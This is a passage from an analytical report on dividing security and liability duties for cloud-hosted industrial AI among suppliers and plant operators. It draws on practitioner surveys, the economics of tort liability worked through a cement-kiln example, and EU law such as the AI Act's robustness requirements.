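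Ten of these organisations were in cybersecurity, five in healthcare and four in government. The closest to a factory was a single food processor. When Kumar and colleagues asked which attack would hurt most, ten organisations chose poisoning, and none chose a physical adversarial example or an attack on the machine-learning supply chain. Respondents could pick only one attack, so they may still have considered the others harmful. Kumar and colleagues suggest that physical attacks ranked low because the organisations did not have physical products such as cars or drones. An industrial business such as a cement company might have answered differently.

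### Studies since 2020

Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues (2021), in *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning*, studied how developers think about security. "Industrial" here means that the developers worked in companies rather than universities. The developers often confused the security of machine learning with threats and defences that have no direct connection to it. This could mislead a buyer such as the kiln's operator, who might ask the developer whether the model is secure. The developer may honestly answer yes, meaning that the model's server requires a password, and the operator may then think that someone has tested the model against altered temperature readings.

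According to Bieringer and colleagues, the same developers understood better than many academic researchers that security is a property of a whole workflow with many components, rather than of a single model. That is closer to the situation at the kiln, where an attacker can choose between the sensor, the archive, the link and the server. But a developer who sees the whole workflow may still not know who should protect the parts that belong to other companies.

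A larger survey, *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022), covered 139 practitioners. The number of defences an organisation had depended on whether it had been exposed to threats or expected to become a target. Choosing defences this way is a reasonable use of a security budget, but it works badly when several companies share a system. The operator of a cement plant may think nobody would bother to attack it, but an attacker might want to reach the developer's other customers through the same model.

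Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, surveyed 12 professionals, some of whom they recruited at a 2023 conference for women in cybersecurity. Respondents with a background in security were more concerned about adversarial attacks, while a background in machine learning had no statistically significant association with concern. This would be important if it held generally, since machine-learning specialists build the models. The p-values (the probability that chance alone would produce an association at least as strong) were 0.017 and 0.035 for two measures of security background, and 0.056 and 0.101 for two measures of machine-learning background. This evidence is thin because, with only 12 respondents, one or two different answers could have changed which p-values fell below the usual cut-off of 0.05.

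Kakkad and colleagues also cite a study by Boenisch and colleagues, who interviewed 72 participants and concluded that machine-learning practitioners had low awareness of security threats because they put functionality first in their work. This explanation is more plausible than carelessness, since a developer whose customer wants to save fuel will spend most of the project on that unless the customer or the developer's managers also ask for resistance to attack.

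By 2026 security staff were explicitly asking who is responsible. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) studies the use of language models in security operations centres, the teams that monitor an organisation's networks for attacks. One manager in the study asked, "If an LLM makes a mistake, who is responsible?" Security chiefs and managers also questioned who controlled the use of these models. One practitioner in the EU was convinced there were no regulations, while another considered the regulations "showstoppers", especially for automation. The participants were discussing tools for their own work, not AI in a factory, but an industrial company may well ask similar staff to approve its cloud-hosted AI.

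Security teams have also taken on more formal duties. The SANS Institute's *AI use in cybersecurity jumped from 50% to 78% in a year* (2026) reports on a separate survey of 536 cybersecurity and IT practitioners, which found that 76 per cent of security teams have a role in governing their organisation's AI. More than half of respondents said that no formal audit framework existed to support this work, so their teams may have to approve AI systems without an agreed way to examine them.

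The situation has probably improved since 2020 in that more security staff now have some responsibility for AI. The comparison is loose, because Kumar and colleagues asked about assigning staff to deal with adversarial attacks, whereas a role in AI governance may consist of writing rules about chatbots. None of the later studies put the same questions to a group of manufacturers, so it is unclear whether factories are now less likely to assume that their suppliers have dealt with these attacks.

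### Has the confusion caused harm?

Incidents in OT are common, but the available figures do not show how often an attack succeeded because two companies had each left a defence to the other. Help Net Security's *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (2026) summarises another SANS survey, which asked 696 practitioners about industrial control systems in general. In the previous 12 months, 34 per cent had a cyber incident, and 72 per cent of the incidents caused downtime. The most often cited types were ransomware and compromised logins shared between IT and OT, at 31 per cent each, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds* (2026).

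To count such cases, an investigator would have to establish who could have stopped each attack and who each company had believed was responsible. The surveys and interviews described here cover people at separate organisations, and none compares a plant's answers with those of its own developer, host and vendor. A study that made this comparison for even 20 plants would be more informative on this question than another large survey of plant operators.

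### Why responsibility is unclear

Most plants divide the relevant work among teams that developed separately. The IT team looks after office networks and cloud accounts, the OT team looks after controllers, and data specialists, if there are any, look after models. Help Net Security's *Even with OT network visibility, critical infrastructure operators struggle with legacy equipment* (2026) reports a Palo Alto Networks survey of more than 1,600 security and operations leaders. Seventy-four per cent had not integrated their IT and OT security operations. Of these, 44 per cent blamed incompatible technology and 44 per cent differing priorities. Palo Alto Networks sells security products, so it has an interest in the finding, but people who work in factories also recognise the split.

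In Help Net Security's *Stop fixing OT security with IT thinking*, Ejona Preçi, security chief of the manufacturer Lindal Group, explains that IT security relies on frequent updates and restarts, but an industrial controller may run for years without interruption, and stopping it can stop production. She adds that AI complicates the boundary between IT and OT because its data passes through both. At the cement plant, the IT team might want to update the software on the cloud link immediately, while the OT team wants to wait for the kiln's next planned shutdown. Perhaps neither team thinks it is responsible for checking the model's training records.

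IT and OT teams seem to be moving closer together. In the SANS survey on AI threats, shared IT and OT budgets rose to 46 per cent. But companies can share a budget without assigning anyone to test whether the model can be fooled. Gupta and Dasgupta pointed out that data scientists have well-established job descriptions that cover training and testing models. A data scientist can do all of this work, including testing for accuracy, without ever trying to fool the model.

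The people who work with the machinery may also be missing when a company rehearses its response. In SANS's general survey of industrial control systems, leaders said 83 per cent of their discussion-based exercises for OT incidents required IT security staff, but only 58 per cent required plant managers and frontline engineers and operators. Leaders were also more confident than practitioners. All the leaders who answered expected their plants to keep running if an attacker compromised the whole IT system, but only 15 per cent of practitioners said critical processes could run safely by hand for more than 48 hours, and 40 per cent did not know.

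The two groups answered somewhat different questions, and the group of leaders was smaller. Losing the kiln's AI would also be less serious than losing its whole control system, since the ordinary controller would still work. Even so, a survey of executives alone will probably overstate how ready companies are for an attack on their AI.

Buyers also have trouble seeing how a model works. Kumar and colleagues called machine-learning environments "illegible" to security analysts, who could not see what was happening inside them. An analyst at the cement plant can look for a strange login or unusual network traffic. But if an attacker has made a temperature sensor read slightly low, the analyst may see neither, and the production staff may blame the fuel for the kiln's behaviour. Each team can then reasonably conclude that the other should handle the problem.

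One engineer in the 2020 interviews did not expect any system to be immune from manipulation, but wanted to know its confidence levels, its expected performance, how it might fail and what the worst possible outcome would be. For the kiln, working out the worst outcome takes both the developer, who could describe how the model fails, and the operator, who could say what that failure would do to the lining.

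Smaller plants have fewer people to work out who is responsible. Brintrup and colleagues cite UK figures from 2022 in which 68 per cent of large companies had adopted at least one AI technology, compared with 34 per cent of medium-sized and 15 per cent of small ones. The figures are old and cover companies of all kinds. Brintrup and colleagues also describe a shortage of AI skills in manufacturing training, especially the skills needed to make AI trustworthy. A small plant buying its first AI system may have nobody who can judge the developer's answers, even if it knows what to ask.

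Dependence on a few people and suppliers is common in OT even without AI. In SANS's general survey, 68 per cent of respondents said that losing one or two veteran employees would delay their response to an incident or create severe risk. If their main automation vendor disappeared, 58 per cent would be unable to operate within a year. Yet only 20 per cent had a fully functional programme for managing supplier risks. A cloud-hosted AI adds at least one more supplier. The cement plant's control engineer may have known the automation vendor's service staff for years but not know whom to call at the model developer when the setpoints look wrong.

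## On what principle should the duties be divided?

The attacker is most to blame for an attack on the kiln. But investigators often cannot find the attacker, and one they do find may be unable to pay for a ruined lining. In practice, the duties have to be divided among the companies that could have prevented the attack or limited the damage.

Economists and lawyers developed most of the principles for dividing duties while thinking about ordinary accidents, such as a car hitting a pedestrian. To make the principles easier to compare, this section uses invented numbers for one plant over one year.

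Suppose an attack on the kiln's AI has a 5 per cent chance of happening and would cost the operator €4m in repairs and lost production. The automation vendor could update its controller to reject suspicious setpoints. One update serves many customers, so it costs only €1,500 per plant. For €40,000, the operator could install independent temperature sensors and pay staff to check them.

| Who acts | Cost of precautions | Chance of a successful attack | Expected loss | Total expected cost |
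|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | €0 | 5% | €200,000 | €200,000 |
| Vendor only | €1,500 | 2% | €80,000 | €81,500 |
| Operator only | €40,000 | 1.5% | €60,000 | €100,000 |
| Both | €41,500 | 0.5% | €20,000 | €61,500 |

The expected loss is the chance of an attack multiplied by €4m. The total is lowest when both the vendor and the operator act. But the operator's sensors, which cut the chance of an attack by 3.5 percentage points on their own, cut it by only 1.5 points once the vendor has updated the controller.

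### The cheapest way to avoid the harm

The American legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that accident law should minimise the cost of accidents plus the cost of avoiding them. One way is to make the loss fall on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. In *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (1972), Calabresi and Hirschoff asked which party is in the best position to compare the cost of an accident with the cost of avoiding it, and to act on the result. A court can then make that party pay for accidents and leave it to work out the right precaution.

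In the example, the cheapest cost avoider is the vendor, which can remove €120,000 of expected loss for €1,500. If only the vendor acts, the total is €81,500, which is the best result one party can achieve alone but €20,000 worse than when both act. The principle works well when one party's effort can replace another's, but the vendor's software update cannot replace a second thermometer in the kiln.

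The vendor may also be the wrong party to compare the costs. It knows the cost of the update, but only the operator knows the cost of a ruined lining and six weeks without clinker.

### The Hand formula

A court can instead ask whether each party took enough care. The American judge Learned Hand gave a formula for this in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947). The barge *Anna C* broke loose in New York Harbor after a tug's deckhand and another company's harbourmaster adjusted its mooring lines. It drifted into a tanker's propeller, which made a hole in the barge, and sank with its cargo of flour. The barge's attendant had been away for 21 hours without an excuse.

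Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability P that the barge would break away, the size L of the resulting injury and the burden B of adequate precautions. A party is negligent if it omits a precaution for which

B < PL.

Hand was judging the company that owned the lost barge. An attendant could not have stopped the barge from breaking loose, so the owner recovered all of its collision damage from the other two companies. But an attendant would have found the leak, and two nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept the barge afloat. The three companies therefore each bore a third of the loss from the sinking. By the same reasoning, if the kiln's operator ignored a week of bad clinker samples, it would share the cost of that week's damage, but not the cost of damage it had no chance to prevent.

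Most precautions against attack remove only part of the risk, so B should be compared with the reduction in expected loss. After the vendor's update, the remaining expected loss is €80,000, and the operator's sensors would remove €60,000 of it. The sensors are therefore worth buying at their actual price of €40,000, but would not be at €70,000, even though that is less than the full €80,000. The vendor's update removes €40,000 of expected loss even if the operator has already acted, well above its cost of €1,500. The Hand formula therefore requires both parties to act.

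Hand declined to make a general rule about when a barge needs an attendant, because the danger varies with the weather and the traffic. The same caution applies to industrial AI, where omitting a cap on setpoints might be negligent for a kiln but reasonable for a machine that sorts biscuits.

### What each liability rule produces

Companies choose precautions based on their own costs rather than the total cost, and their own costs depend on who pays after an attack. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) compares the main liability rules on this basis, and *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008) summarises the later theory. Under strict liability, the injurer pays for the harm however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less than due care, the level set by the court. If contributory negligence is a defence, a careless victim cannot recover the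 loss.

The next table applies these rules to the example, with the vendor as the injurer and the operator as the victim. It also includes an equal split of every loss. It assumes that each party knows the figures, minimises its own cost and can pay, that courts make no mistakes, and that the parties make no separate deal.

| Rule | Does the vendor act? | Does the operator act? | Total expected cost |
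|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor never pays | No | Yes | €100,000 |
| The vendor always pays | Yes | No | €81,500 |
| Each pays half of every loss | Yes | No | €81,500 |
| The vendor pays only if it omitted the update | Yes | Yes | €61,500 |
| The vendor pays unless the operator omitted the sensors | Yes | Yes | €61,500 |

If the vendor never pays for the loss, it saves €1,500 by doing nothing, but if it always pays, the operator has no reason to spend €40,000 on prevention.

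The negligence rule works because each party has a different reason to act. The vendor spends €1,500 to avoid being liable. The operator then knows that it will bear any loss itself, so it buys the sensors because its costs would be €60,000 with them and €80,000 without them.

Shared responsibility can produce a good or a bad result, depending on how the loss is divided. Under an equal split, the operator would not buy the sensors. After the vendor's update, they reduce the expected loss by €60,000, but the operator would save only €30,000 and would have to pay €40,000 for them. The operator will buy them only if it bears more than two-thirds of any loss. The vendor has to bear more than 3.75 per cent, or its share of the saving will not cover the €1,500 cost of the update. Any split that meets both conditions would lead both to act.

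The last two rules in the table lead to the same precautions but divide the costs differently. Under the negligence rule, the vendor's expected cost is €1,500 and the operator's is €60,000. Under strict liability with a defence of contributory negligence, the vendor's is €21,500 and the operator's is €40,000. The difference is the €20,000 of expected loss that remains when everyone has been careful. *Sharing Residual Liability* (Carbonara, Guerra and Parisi, 2016) revisits the cheapest-cost-avoider principle by considering whether the parties should share this remaining loss.

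Who bears the remaining loss also affects how much AI the plant uses. Shavell showed that a party that can avoid liability by being careful will do too much of a risky activity. A vendor that does not bear the remaining loss may connect too many kilns to AI, and an operator that does not bear it may run its kiln under AI control too often. Shavell proved that no liability rule based only on care and harm can correct both problems.

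### When bargaining would repair a bad rule

The vendor and the operator already do business together, so they can agree on a better arrangement than the legal rule. Suppose the vendor never pays for an attack. The operator buys its sensors and still expects to lose €60,000 a year. The controller update would save the operator another €40,000, so it gains by paying the vendor any price between €1,500 and €40,000 for the update. If the vendor always pays for an attack, it gains by giving the operator between €40,000 and €60,000 to install the sensors. Either deal reduces the total to €61,500.

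Shavell reached a similar result for sellers and customers in general. If customers know exactly how risky each seller's product is, the liability rule does not matter, because they will avoid a seller that takes too little care. His example is a restaurant with a dirty kitchen. But if customers know only the average risk across all restaurants, they cannot tell which kitchens are clean, so no restaurant can charge more for cleaning its kitchen, and each has a reason to leave it dirty.

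This resembles the problem in Akerlof (1970), *The Market for "Lemons"*, which explains how poor products can drive out good ones when buyers cannot judge quality. Anderson, in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), uses the idea to explain why bad security products do well. His example is a town with 100 good used cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000 each. Buyers who cannot tell them apart might offer the average, $2,000. At that price, the owners of good cars keep them, so only the bad ones are for sale and the price falls towards $1,000.

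Two controllers, one with the security update and one without, may look the same to the kiln's operator. If a rival sells the insecure one for €1,500 less, the vendor that includes the update loses business. An independent test can help because it lets the operator see what it is paying for. A guarantee can also help because it is expensive for a vendor whose product is insecure.

Bargaining can also fail when the cost is spread over many customers. Suppose the vendor spends €300,000 a year on the update and has 200 customers, which gives the €1,500 per plant. No single operator would pay more than €40,000, so at least eight would have to contribute, and each would prefer to let the others pay. The vendor can solve this by adding the cost to everyone's price, but only if customers value the update enough not to switch to a cheaper product.

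Some of the people at risk never take part in the negotiation. If carbon monoxide explodes in the kiln's dust filter, it may injure workers or neighbours who had no say in the price of the controller. The model developer may also have a contract with the vendor but none with the operator. The negotiation must cost less than the €38,500 it saves in the first deal or the €20,000 it saves in the second, and legal fees could use up much of either sum.

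### Joint effort and free-riding

Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, modelled what happens when several people keep a system working. With two people, let x₁ and x₂ be their efforts and P(F(x₁, x₂)) the probability that the system works. Person i chooses xᵢ to maximise

P(F)vᵢ − cᵢxᵢ,

where vᵢ is the value of a working system to that person and cᵢ is the cost of a unit of effort. The result depends on F, the way their efforts combine.

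If the efforts add up, so that F = x₁ + x₂, only the party with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does any work, and the other free-rides. The party that works stops when more effort would cost it more than it gains, so total effort is always too low. The wrong party may also do the work. In the kiln example with no vendor liability, the operator spends €40,000 because it bears the whole loss, while the vendor could do something useful for €1,500 but has no reason to.

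If a system's reliability depends on the least effort anyone makes, F = min(x₁, x₂), nobody gains by doing more than the least careful person. Industrial AI is similar when an attacker can choose between the sensor, the archive and the cloud server, since guarding the archive well helps little if the server is open. When some people find effort more burdensome than others do, adding people makes such a system less reliable, because the group is more likely to include someone who finds it very burdensome.

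If only the greatest effort counts, so that F = max(x₁, x₂), one person should do the work and the rest can safely rely on it. A cap on the kiln's fuel setpoint comes close to this case, because one cap is enough if it works and nothing can bypass it.

Varian found that the right liability rule also depends on how the parties' efforts combine. When efforts add up, the law can place the whole loss on whoever can reduce the risk at the lowest cost, as Calabresi's principle suggests. When security depends on whoever makes the least effort, that rule doesn't work in general, and the law needs a standard of due care for everyone. With a standard, each party also knows how much care to expect from the others. A plant with several possible points of attack is usually closer to the second case.

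*Network Reliability As A Public Good, And What To Do About It*, a post on the economics blog Knowledge Problem, objects that free-riding may do no harm. If the person with the most at stake would choose the same level of reliability anyway, it doesn't matter that others contribute nothing. This can happen when one person's effort can fully replace everyone else's. The kiln operator's effort cannot do that, and its best effort on its own leaves the total cost €38,500 higher than necessary.

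Anderson gives some evidence, from a survey of cash machine fraud, that incentives affect security. In the US, banks had to prove that a customer who disputed a withdrawal was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. The US banks spent less on security than the European ones but suffered much less fraud, because they spent the money more effectively. The countries differed in other ways too, so the survey cannot show that the burden of proof explains the whole difference. But it is a reason not to let a supplier run a system while its customers have to prove every fault.

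### When nobody knows the probabilities

All these calculations use a 5 per cent chance of attack, a figure no plant could justify because so little is known about attacks on industrial AI outside the laboratory. The next table varies the chance of attack with no precautions, and assumes that each precaution still removes the same proportion of the risk.

| Chance with no precautions | Neither acts | Vendor only | Operator only | Both act |
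|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | €40,000 | €17,500 | €52,000 | €45,500 |
| 3% | €120,000 | €49,500 | €76,000 | €53,500 |
| 5% | €200,000 | €81,500 | €100,000 | €61,500 |
| 10% | €400,000 | €161,500 | €160,000 | €81,500 |

The vendor's update lowers the total in every row. It is worth its cost whenever the chance of attack is above about 0.2 per cent, even if the operator has already acted. Once the vendor has acted, the operator's sensors are worth buying only if the chance is above about 3.3 per cent. If only one party acts, the vendor achieves the better result at lower chances of attack, but the operator does at 10 per cent. A court would therefore have good grounds to call the vendor negligent for omitting the update, but it would be much less sure that an operator without the sensors was negligent.

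The chance of attack also depends on the defences, because attackers choose their targets. When Varian added an attacker to his model, the outcome depended on each side's cost of effort relative to its potential gain. If this ratio is lower for the defender, the attacker gives up, and the defender needs only enough effort to deter them. If the ratio is lower for the attacker, the defender has to make the greatest effort it can. An attacker with no interest in cement may therefore be easy to deter, whereas a hostile government may keep trying.

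The parties may honestly disagree about how likely an attack is to cause harm. Franzoni studied liability when injurer and victim hold different beliefs about that probability. Precautions depend on the injurer's belief under strict liability and on the victim's under negligence. Franzoni concludes that negligence is the better rule if the injurer thinks harm more likely than the victim does. If the injurer thinks it less likely, strict liability is better, with damages greater than the harm. So if the kiln's vendor thinks attacks are far-fetched and the operator does not, Franzoni's analysis favours making the vendor strictly liable for more than the full loss.

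Another response is to stop asking courts to make this calculation. *The Economics of Strict Liability* summarises an argument by Professor Rizzo that courts cannot measure social cost or reliably identify the cheaper cost avoider in a changing world. He prefers strict liability because it is more certain. Shavell agrees that it requires less information, since the court needs to observe only the harm, while under a negligence rule it must also calculate the best level of care and observe the actual level. He adds that courts' errors in judging negligence can lead companies to take too much care.

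The example partly supports Rizzo's objection. Making the vendor always pay costs €20,000 more than the best rule if the chance of attack is 5 per cent, but gives the best result if the chance is 3 per cent. It does much worse at 10 per cent, where the operator's inaction raises the total cost from €81,500 to €161,500.

Any form of liability is also weaker if attacks go unrecognised. Shavell explains that if injurers pay for only a fraction q of the harm they cause, damages have to be 1/q times the harm to give them the right incentive. If half of all attacks on kilns were mistaken for drift, the damages for the other half would have to double. In practice nobody could know q, so good records may work better than higher damages.

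### Responsibility among many hands

We can use the economic principles to decide who should act, but not who is to blame when several companies have each contributed a little to a failure. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this "the problem of many hands" in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). He was writing about government, where so many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard to say who is responsible for the result. Thompson argued for judging individuals by what they contributed and what they could have known. He opposed blaming only the person at the top, who may have had little to do with the decision, or only the organisation as a whole, which lets its members off. He also rejected the excuse that somebody else would have done the same thing.

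Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem to software in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). She described three further obstacles to accountability: people treat bugs as inevitable, they blame the computer, and companies claim ownership of their software while refusing liability for it. Her remedies included clearer standards of care and strict liability for some software.

If someone poisons a kiln's temperature archive, the operator could say that the developer should have checked the records, and the developer could say that it relied on its customer. The cloud host could say that it only ran the model, and the vendor that its controller only carried out the model's commands. Each of these claims may be true. Thompson's approach is to ask what each company contributed and what it should have known, instead of looking for one company that caused everything.

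Nissenbaum also separated accountability from liability. Compensation for the lining has to add up to its cost, so if one company pays more, another pays less. Accountability is not split this way, so the operator can be fully accountable for leaving the archive open and the developer can also be fully accountable for training on it without checking it.

### The case for the supplier

Suppliers can often protect many plants with one piece of work. The undated trade article *The Stakes are Getting Higher for Manufacturers* says the burden of AI governance "falls squarely on the SaaS provider", the company that rents out software over the internet. It expects the provider to build in safeguards against prompt injection and keep testing them. But the article promotes software that gives instructions to factory workers, and it assumes that experts will check high-risk outputs. Experts have less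 time to check the outputs of an AI that controls a kiln.

The US government supported a broader version of this view in March 2023. The Biden administration's *National Cybersecurity Strategy* argued that responsibility should fall on those best able to prevent harm, and that software makers with market power were using contracts to escape it. It proposed a law that would stop them from disclaiming all liability and set higher standards of care for software in particular high-risk uses. A safe harbour would have protected companies that followed good development practices from some of that liability.

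The proposal was the main US attempt to shift liability to software makers, but it produced no general rule. It needed legislation, which Congress had not passed when Biden left office in January 2025. That month, Biden also ordered steps to make the government's software suppliers submit evidence of secure development, but President Trump dropped those steps in June 2025.

One objection is that suppliers do not know how customers will use their products. Plant Engineering's *Cybersecurity required for safe IIoT robots* quotes Nathaniel Cole, a security tester, who says that robot makers want customers to be able to use an arm and its attachments in many ways and cannot foresee them all. The maker of the kiln's controller, for example, may sell the same model to dairies.

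Suppliers cannot find every flaw either. Anderson imagines a program with a million bugs, each of which appears on average once in a billion hours of testing. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year will find about one bug in that time. A defender who tests for 10 million hours will find far more, but probably not the one the attacker found. Anderson puts the chance of finding that bug at 10 per cent, but his figures give 1 per cent, which strengthens his point.

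A duty of due care does not require a perfect product. Cole himself suggests that makers should force customers to change default passwords during setup, which makers can do without knowing what those customers produce.

A small developer may also be unable to pay for the harm it causes. If it has €500,000 in assets, a €4m loss is no worse for it than a €500,000 one, so it has too little reason to take care. Shavell lists safety regulation and minimum asset requirements among the remedies. Regulation does not depend on what a company can pay after the harm, and it may sometimes cost less than lawsuits. Shavell cites estimates that the legal system spends a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives.

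### The case for the plant operator

Writers on industrial security rarely argue that the operator should bear the whole burden, but software companies come close to this position when they disclaim liability in their licences. The position deserves serious consideration because the operator decides what the AI may control, can return the kiln to conventional control, and suffers most of the loss.

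Shavell's analysis of durable goods adds another reason. People who own a power mower decide how often to use it, and they will use it too often if the maker compensates them for every accident. Similarly, an operator entitled to full compensation might leave the AI in control during a risky change of fuel, when it would otherwise have switched to manual.

This argument is weaker when the operator cannot judge what it has bought. The operator may be unable to check the developer's model for a backdoor, and the cash-machine survey suggests that suppliers become careless when customers bear the losses. An operator can reduce the problem by demanding tests and by using physical checks that do not require trusting the model. This is realistic for a large cement company, but less so for a small plant with one control engineer.

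### The case for both

Most people who write about industrial security favour sharing the duties. In the Plant Engineering article, Nigel Stanley of the testing company TÜV Rheinland divides them by stage. Manufacturers design secure products, integrators address the risks of each installation, and operators keep the plant secure for as long as the equipment is in use. Gupta and Dasgupta also argue for sharing, because defences against adversarial attack overlap with network, hardware and cloud security.

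Haydock (2020), in *Sharing the Burden of Industrial IoT Security*, adds that the division should depend on how a plant runs its software. An operator that manages its own software has to install updates and watch for intruders, even if it rents the servers. If the software's maker also hosts it, as with the kiln's AI, those duties move to the maker and its hosting company. Haydock managed a product at PTC, which sells industrial software, so he had an interest in customers doing some of the work. But he also assigns software makers duties that apply no matter who runs the software, including secure testing and support for products already in use.

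Shared responsibility is also the easiest position to hold without doing anything. The same Plant Engineering article calls cybersecurity everyone's responsibility, which is as hard to act on as the factory review's appeal to "all the stakeholders". Sharing duties this vaguely allows free-riding and the problem of many hands. Haydock proposes that the cloud provider and its customer negotiate directly to prevent gaps. For the kiln, the developer, the vendor and the integrator would also have to take part.

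In the worked example, it is better for both parties to act than for either to act alone, at least if the chance of attack is above about 3.3 per cent. The example does not support dividing everything equally. The vendor's update is cheap and almost certainly worthwhile, while whether the operator's sensors are worthwhile is a judgement about the particular kiln.

### Tests for a sound division

These principles suggest five tests that the parties can apply to each task.

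Duties should be divided first by ability, because a duty is pointless if the company that has it cannot do the work. The cloud host, for example, cannot cap a setpoint inside the vendor's controller, even if a contract requires it to.

The company also needs enough knowledge to do the task well. If another party has that knowledge, as the operator does when it replaces a thermometer, that party has a duty to pass it on.

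The cost test compares the expense of a precaution with the risk it would remove after everyone else has taken their own precautions. It should use a range of probabilities, since a single estimate can make an expensive precaution look better or worse than it is. If a cheap measure such as the vendor's update is worthwhile across the whole range, there is little reason to argue about who is to blame before adopting it.

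The benefit test is whether the company gains anything by doing the task. The vendor loses €1,500 on the update if it is never liable and its customers cannot tell that the update exists. Someone then has to change the vendor's incentives through a higher price, a guarantee, liability or a legal requirement.

Finally, every task needs one company that is accountable if nobody does it, even if others help, and that company should name a person or role inside it as responsible. A simple way to check is to ask the kiln's developer, host, vendor, integrator and operator separately who examines the temperature archive before retraining. If they give different names, or each names another company, the task has no owner.

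The tests may identify different companies as responsible. Both the developer and the operator are needed to approve a retrained model, but the operator has the most to lose from a bad one, so its process engineer should make the final decision. The old version continues to control the kiln until the engineer signs.

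## What must the makers and sellers of industrial AI do by law?

A legal duty can give the kiln's vendor a reason to provide security updates even when its customers would not pay extra for them. The European Union has done the most to impose such duties on suppliers, mainly through the AI Act, the Machinery Regulation and the Cyber Resilience Act.

The EU amended parts of its 2024 AI Act through the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), formally Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. This regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026 and also amended the Machinery Regulation. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the adopted text, and the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks the changes in the text of the Act.

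| Law | Industrial products it covers | When supplier duties apply |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | Connected hardware and software, such as controllers | Reporting since 11 September 2026, the rest from 11 December 2027 |
| Machinery Regulation | Machines and their safety components | 20 January 2027, with new AI requirements by 2 August 2028 |
| AI Act, Annex III | AI safety components in water, gas, heating and electricity supply | 2 December 2027 |
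| AI Act, Annex I, Section A | AI safety components in pressure equipment, lifts and some other products | 2 August 2028 |

Most of these duties have not yet taken effect. As of October 2026, the kiln's vendor must report certain attacks on its controller, but none of these laws yet requires the developer to build a model that resists poisoning.

### The duty to resist attack

Article 15 of the AI Act requires a high-risk AI system to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to maintain that level throughout its life. Under Article 15(5), the system must also withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to change its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities.

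The paragraph also requires measures, where appropriate, against data poisoning, model poisoning (which corrupts pre-trained components), inputs designed to make the model err, attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model. These measures must cover prevention, detection and response.

A backdoor planted by an outside training service would count as model poisoning. Article 15 does not mention prompt injection, but a court would probably treat it as covered, because an instruction hidden in a contractor's report is an input designed to make a model err. It is less clear whether the article covers insiders, because an employee who is allowed to edit the plant's data archive may not be an "unauthorised third party" when they falsify its data.

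The duty falls on the provider, which the Act defines as whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. The developer of the kiln's AI is the provider if it sells the AI under its own name. A factory that builds AI for its own use is also a provider.

Under Article 15, security measures need only be appropriate to the risks and circumstances, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin. The Act gives no figure for how well a model must perform under attack, so a provider could not tell from Article 15 whether a score like the earlier inspection model's on metal nuts would be good enough for a high-risk system. Article 9 requires the provider to test the system against metrics and thresholds defined in advance, so in practice the provider proposes its own pass mark.

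Nolte and colleagues compare Article 15 with machine learning research in two versions of a paper. The longer one, *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), distinguishes changes in a model's output caused by an adversary from those with other causes, such as a shift in the data. In the workshop version, they conclude that the provisions have shortcomings and that regulators still need benchmarks and measurement methods. Until those exist, two providers could test similar products very differently and both claim in good faith to comply.

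Article 10 also requires training data to be as free of errors as possible. A developer bound by it would need some way to check a customer's records before training on them, for example to notice if a year of temperature readings were a few degrees too low.

### When industrial AI is high-risk

Articles 9, 10 and 15 apply only to high-risk AI, and most industrial AI probably isn't high-risk. A system can be high-risk because of the product it's part of or the field it's used in.

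Article 6(1) sets out the product route. The AI must be a safety component of a product covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, or be such a product itself. The product must also need a conformity assessment by an outside body before its maker can sell it. The listed laws cover pressure equipment, lifts and equipment for explosive atmospheres, among other things. Machinery is also listed, but since July 2026 it has been in a part of the annex that has different consequences.

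The other route is Annex III, a list of sensitive uses. It includes AI safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, but does not list the making of cement, cars, food or chemicals. This route does not require an outside body to assess the product. Suppose the kiln's developer also sells a model that sets the chlorine dose at a waterworks. That model would probably be high-risk because a wrong dose could make people ill, even if it used the same methods as the kiln model.

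Under a grace period, a system already on the market when the high-risk rules start to apply becomes subject to them only if its design changes significantly. According to the recitals (the explanatory part) of the Omnibus, one unit sold before then covers later units of the same type and model. The developer could sell its first chlorine model in November 2027 and keep selling the same design for years.

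This gives the developer a reason to leave a weak model alone, because redesigning it to resist attack could make all the duties apply at once. It is also unclear whether retraining changes the "design", though a routine update with new records probably doesn't and switching to a new type of neural network probably does.

### The kiln under the new Article 6

The Omnibus added two paragraphs on what counts as a safety component. Article 6(1a) excludes AI used only for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation, automation, quality control or a few similar purposes. Despite this exclusion, AI counts as a safety component under Article 6(1b) if its failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety.

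The kiln's developer sells the AI to save fuel, which is performance optimisation. Under the Omnibus's recitals, the provider determines whether a system is meant to perform a safety function, and a system does not have such a function merely because it is part of a regulated product. The developer therefore has a good case under 6(1a), as long as the AI has no other use. If control-room staff also relied on it to warn them of carbon monoxide, it would no longer be used solely for non-safety purposes.

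The test in Article 6(1b) depends on an AI's consequences rather than its purpose. The AI controls the kiln's exhaust fan as well as its fuel. If it gives the kiln too little air, carbon monoxide can build up and explode in the dust filter, which could injure workers. On those facts, the AI is a safety component even though its developer only wanted to save fuel.

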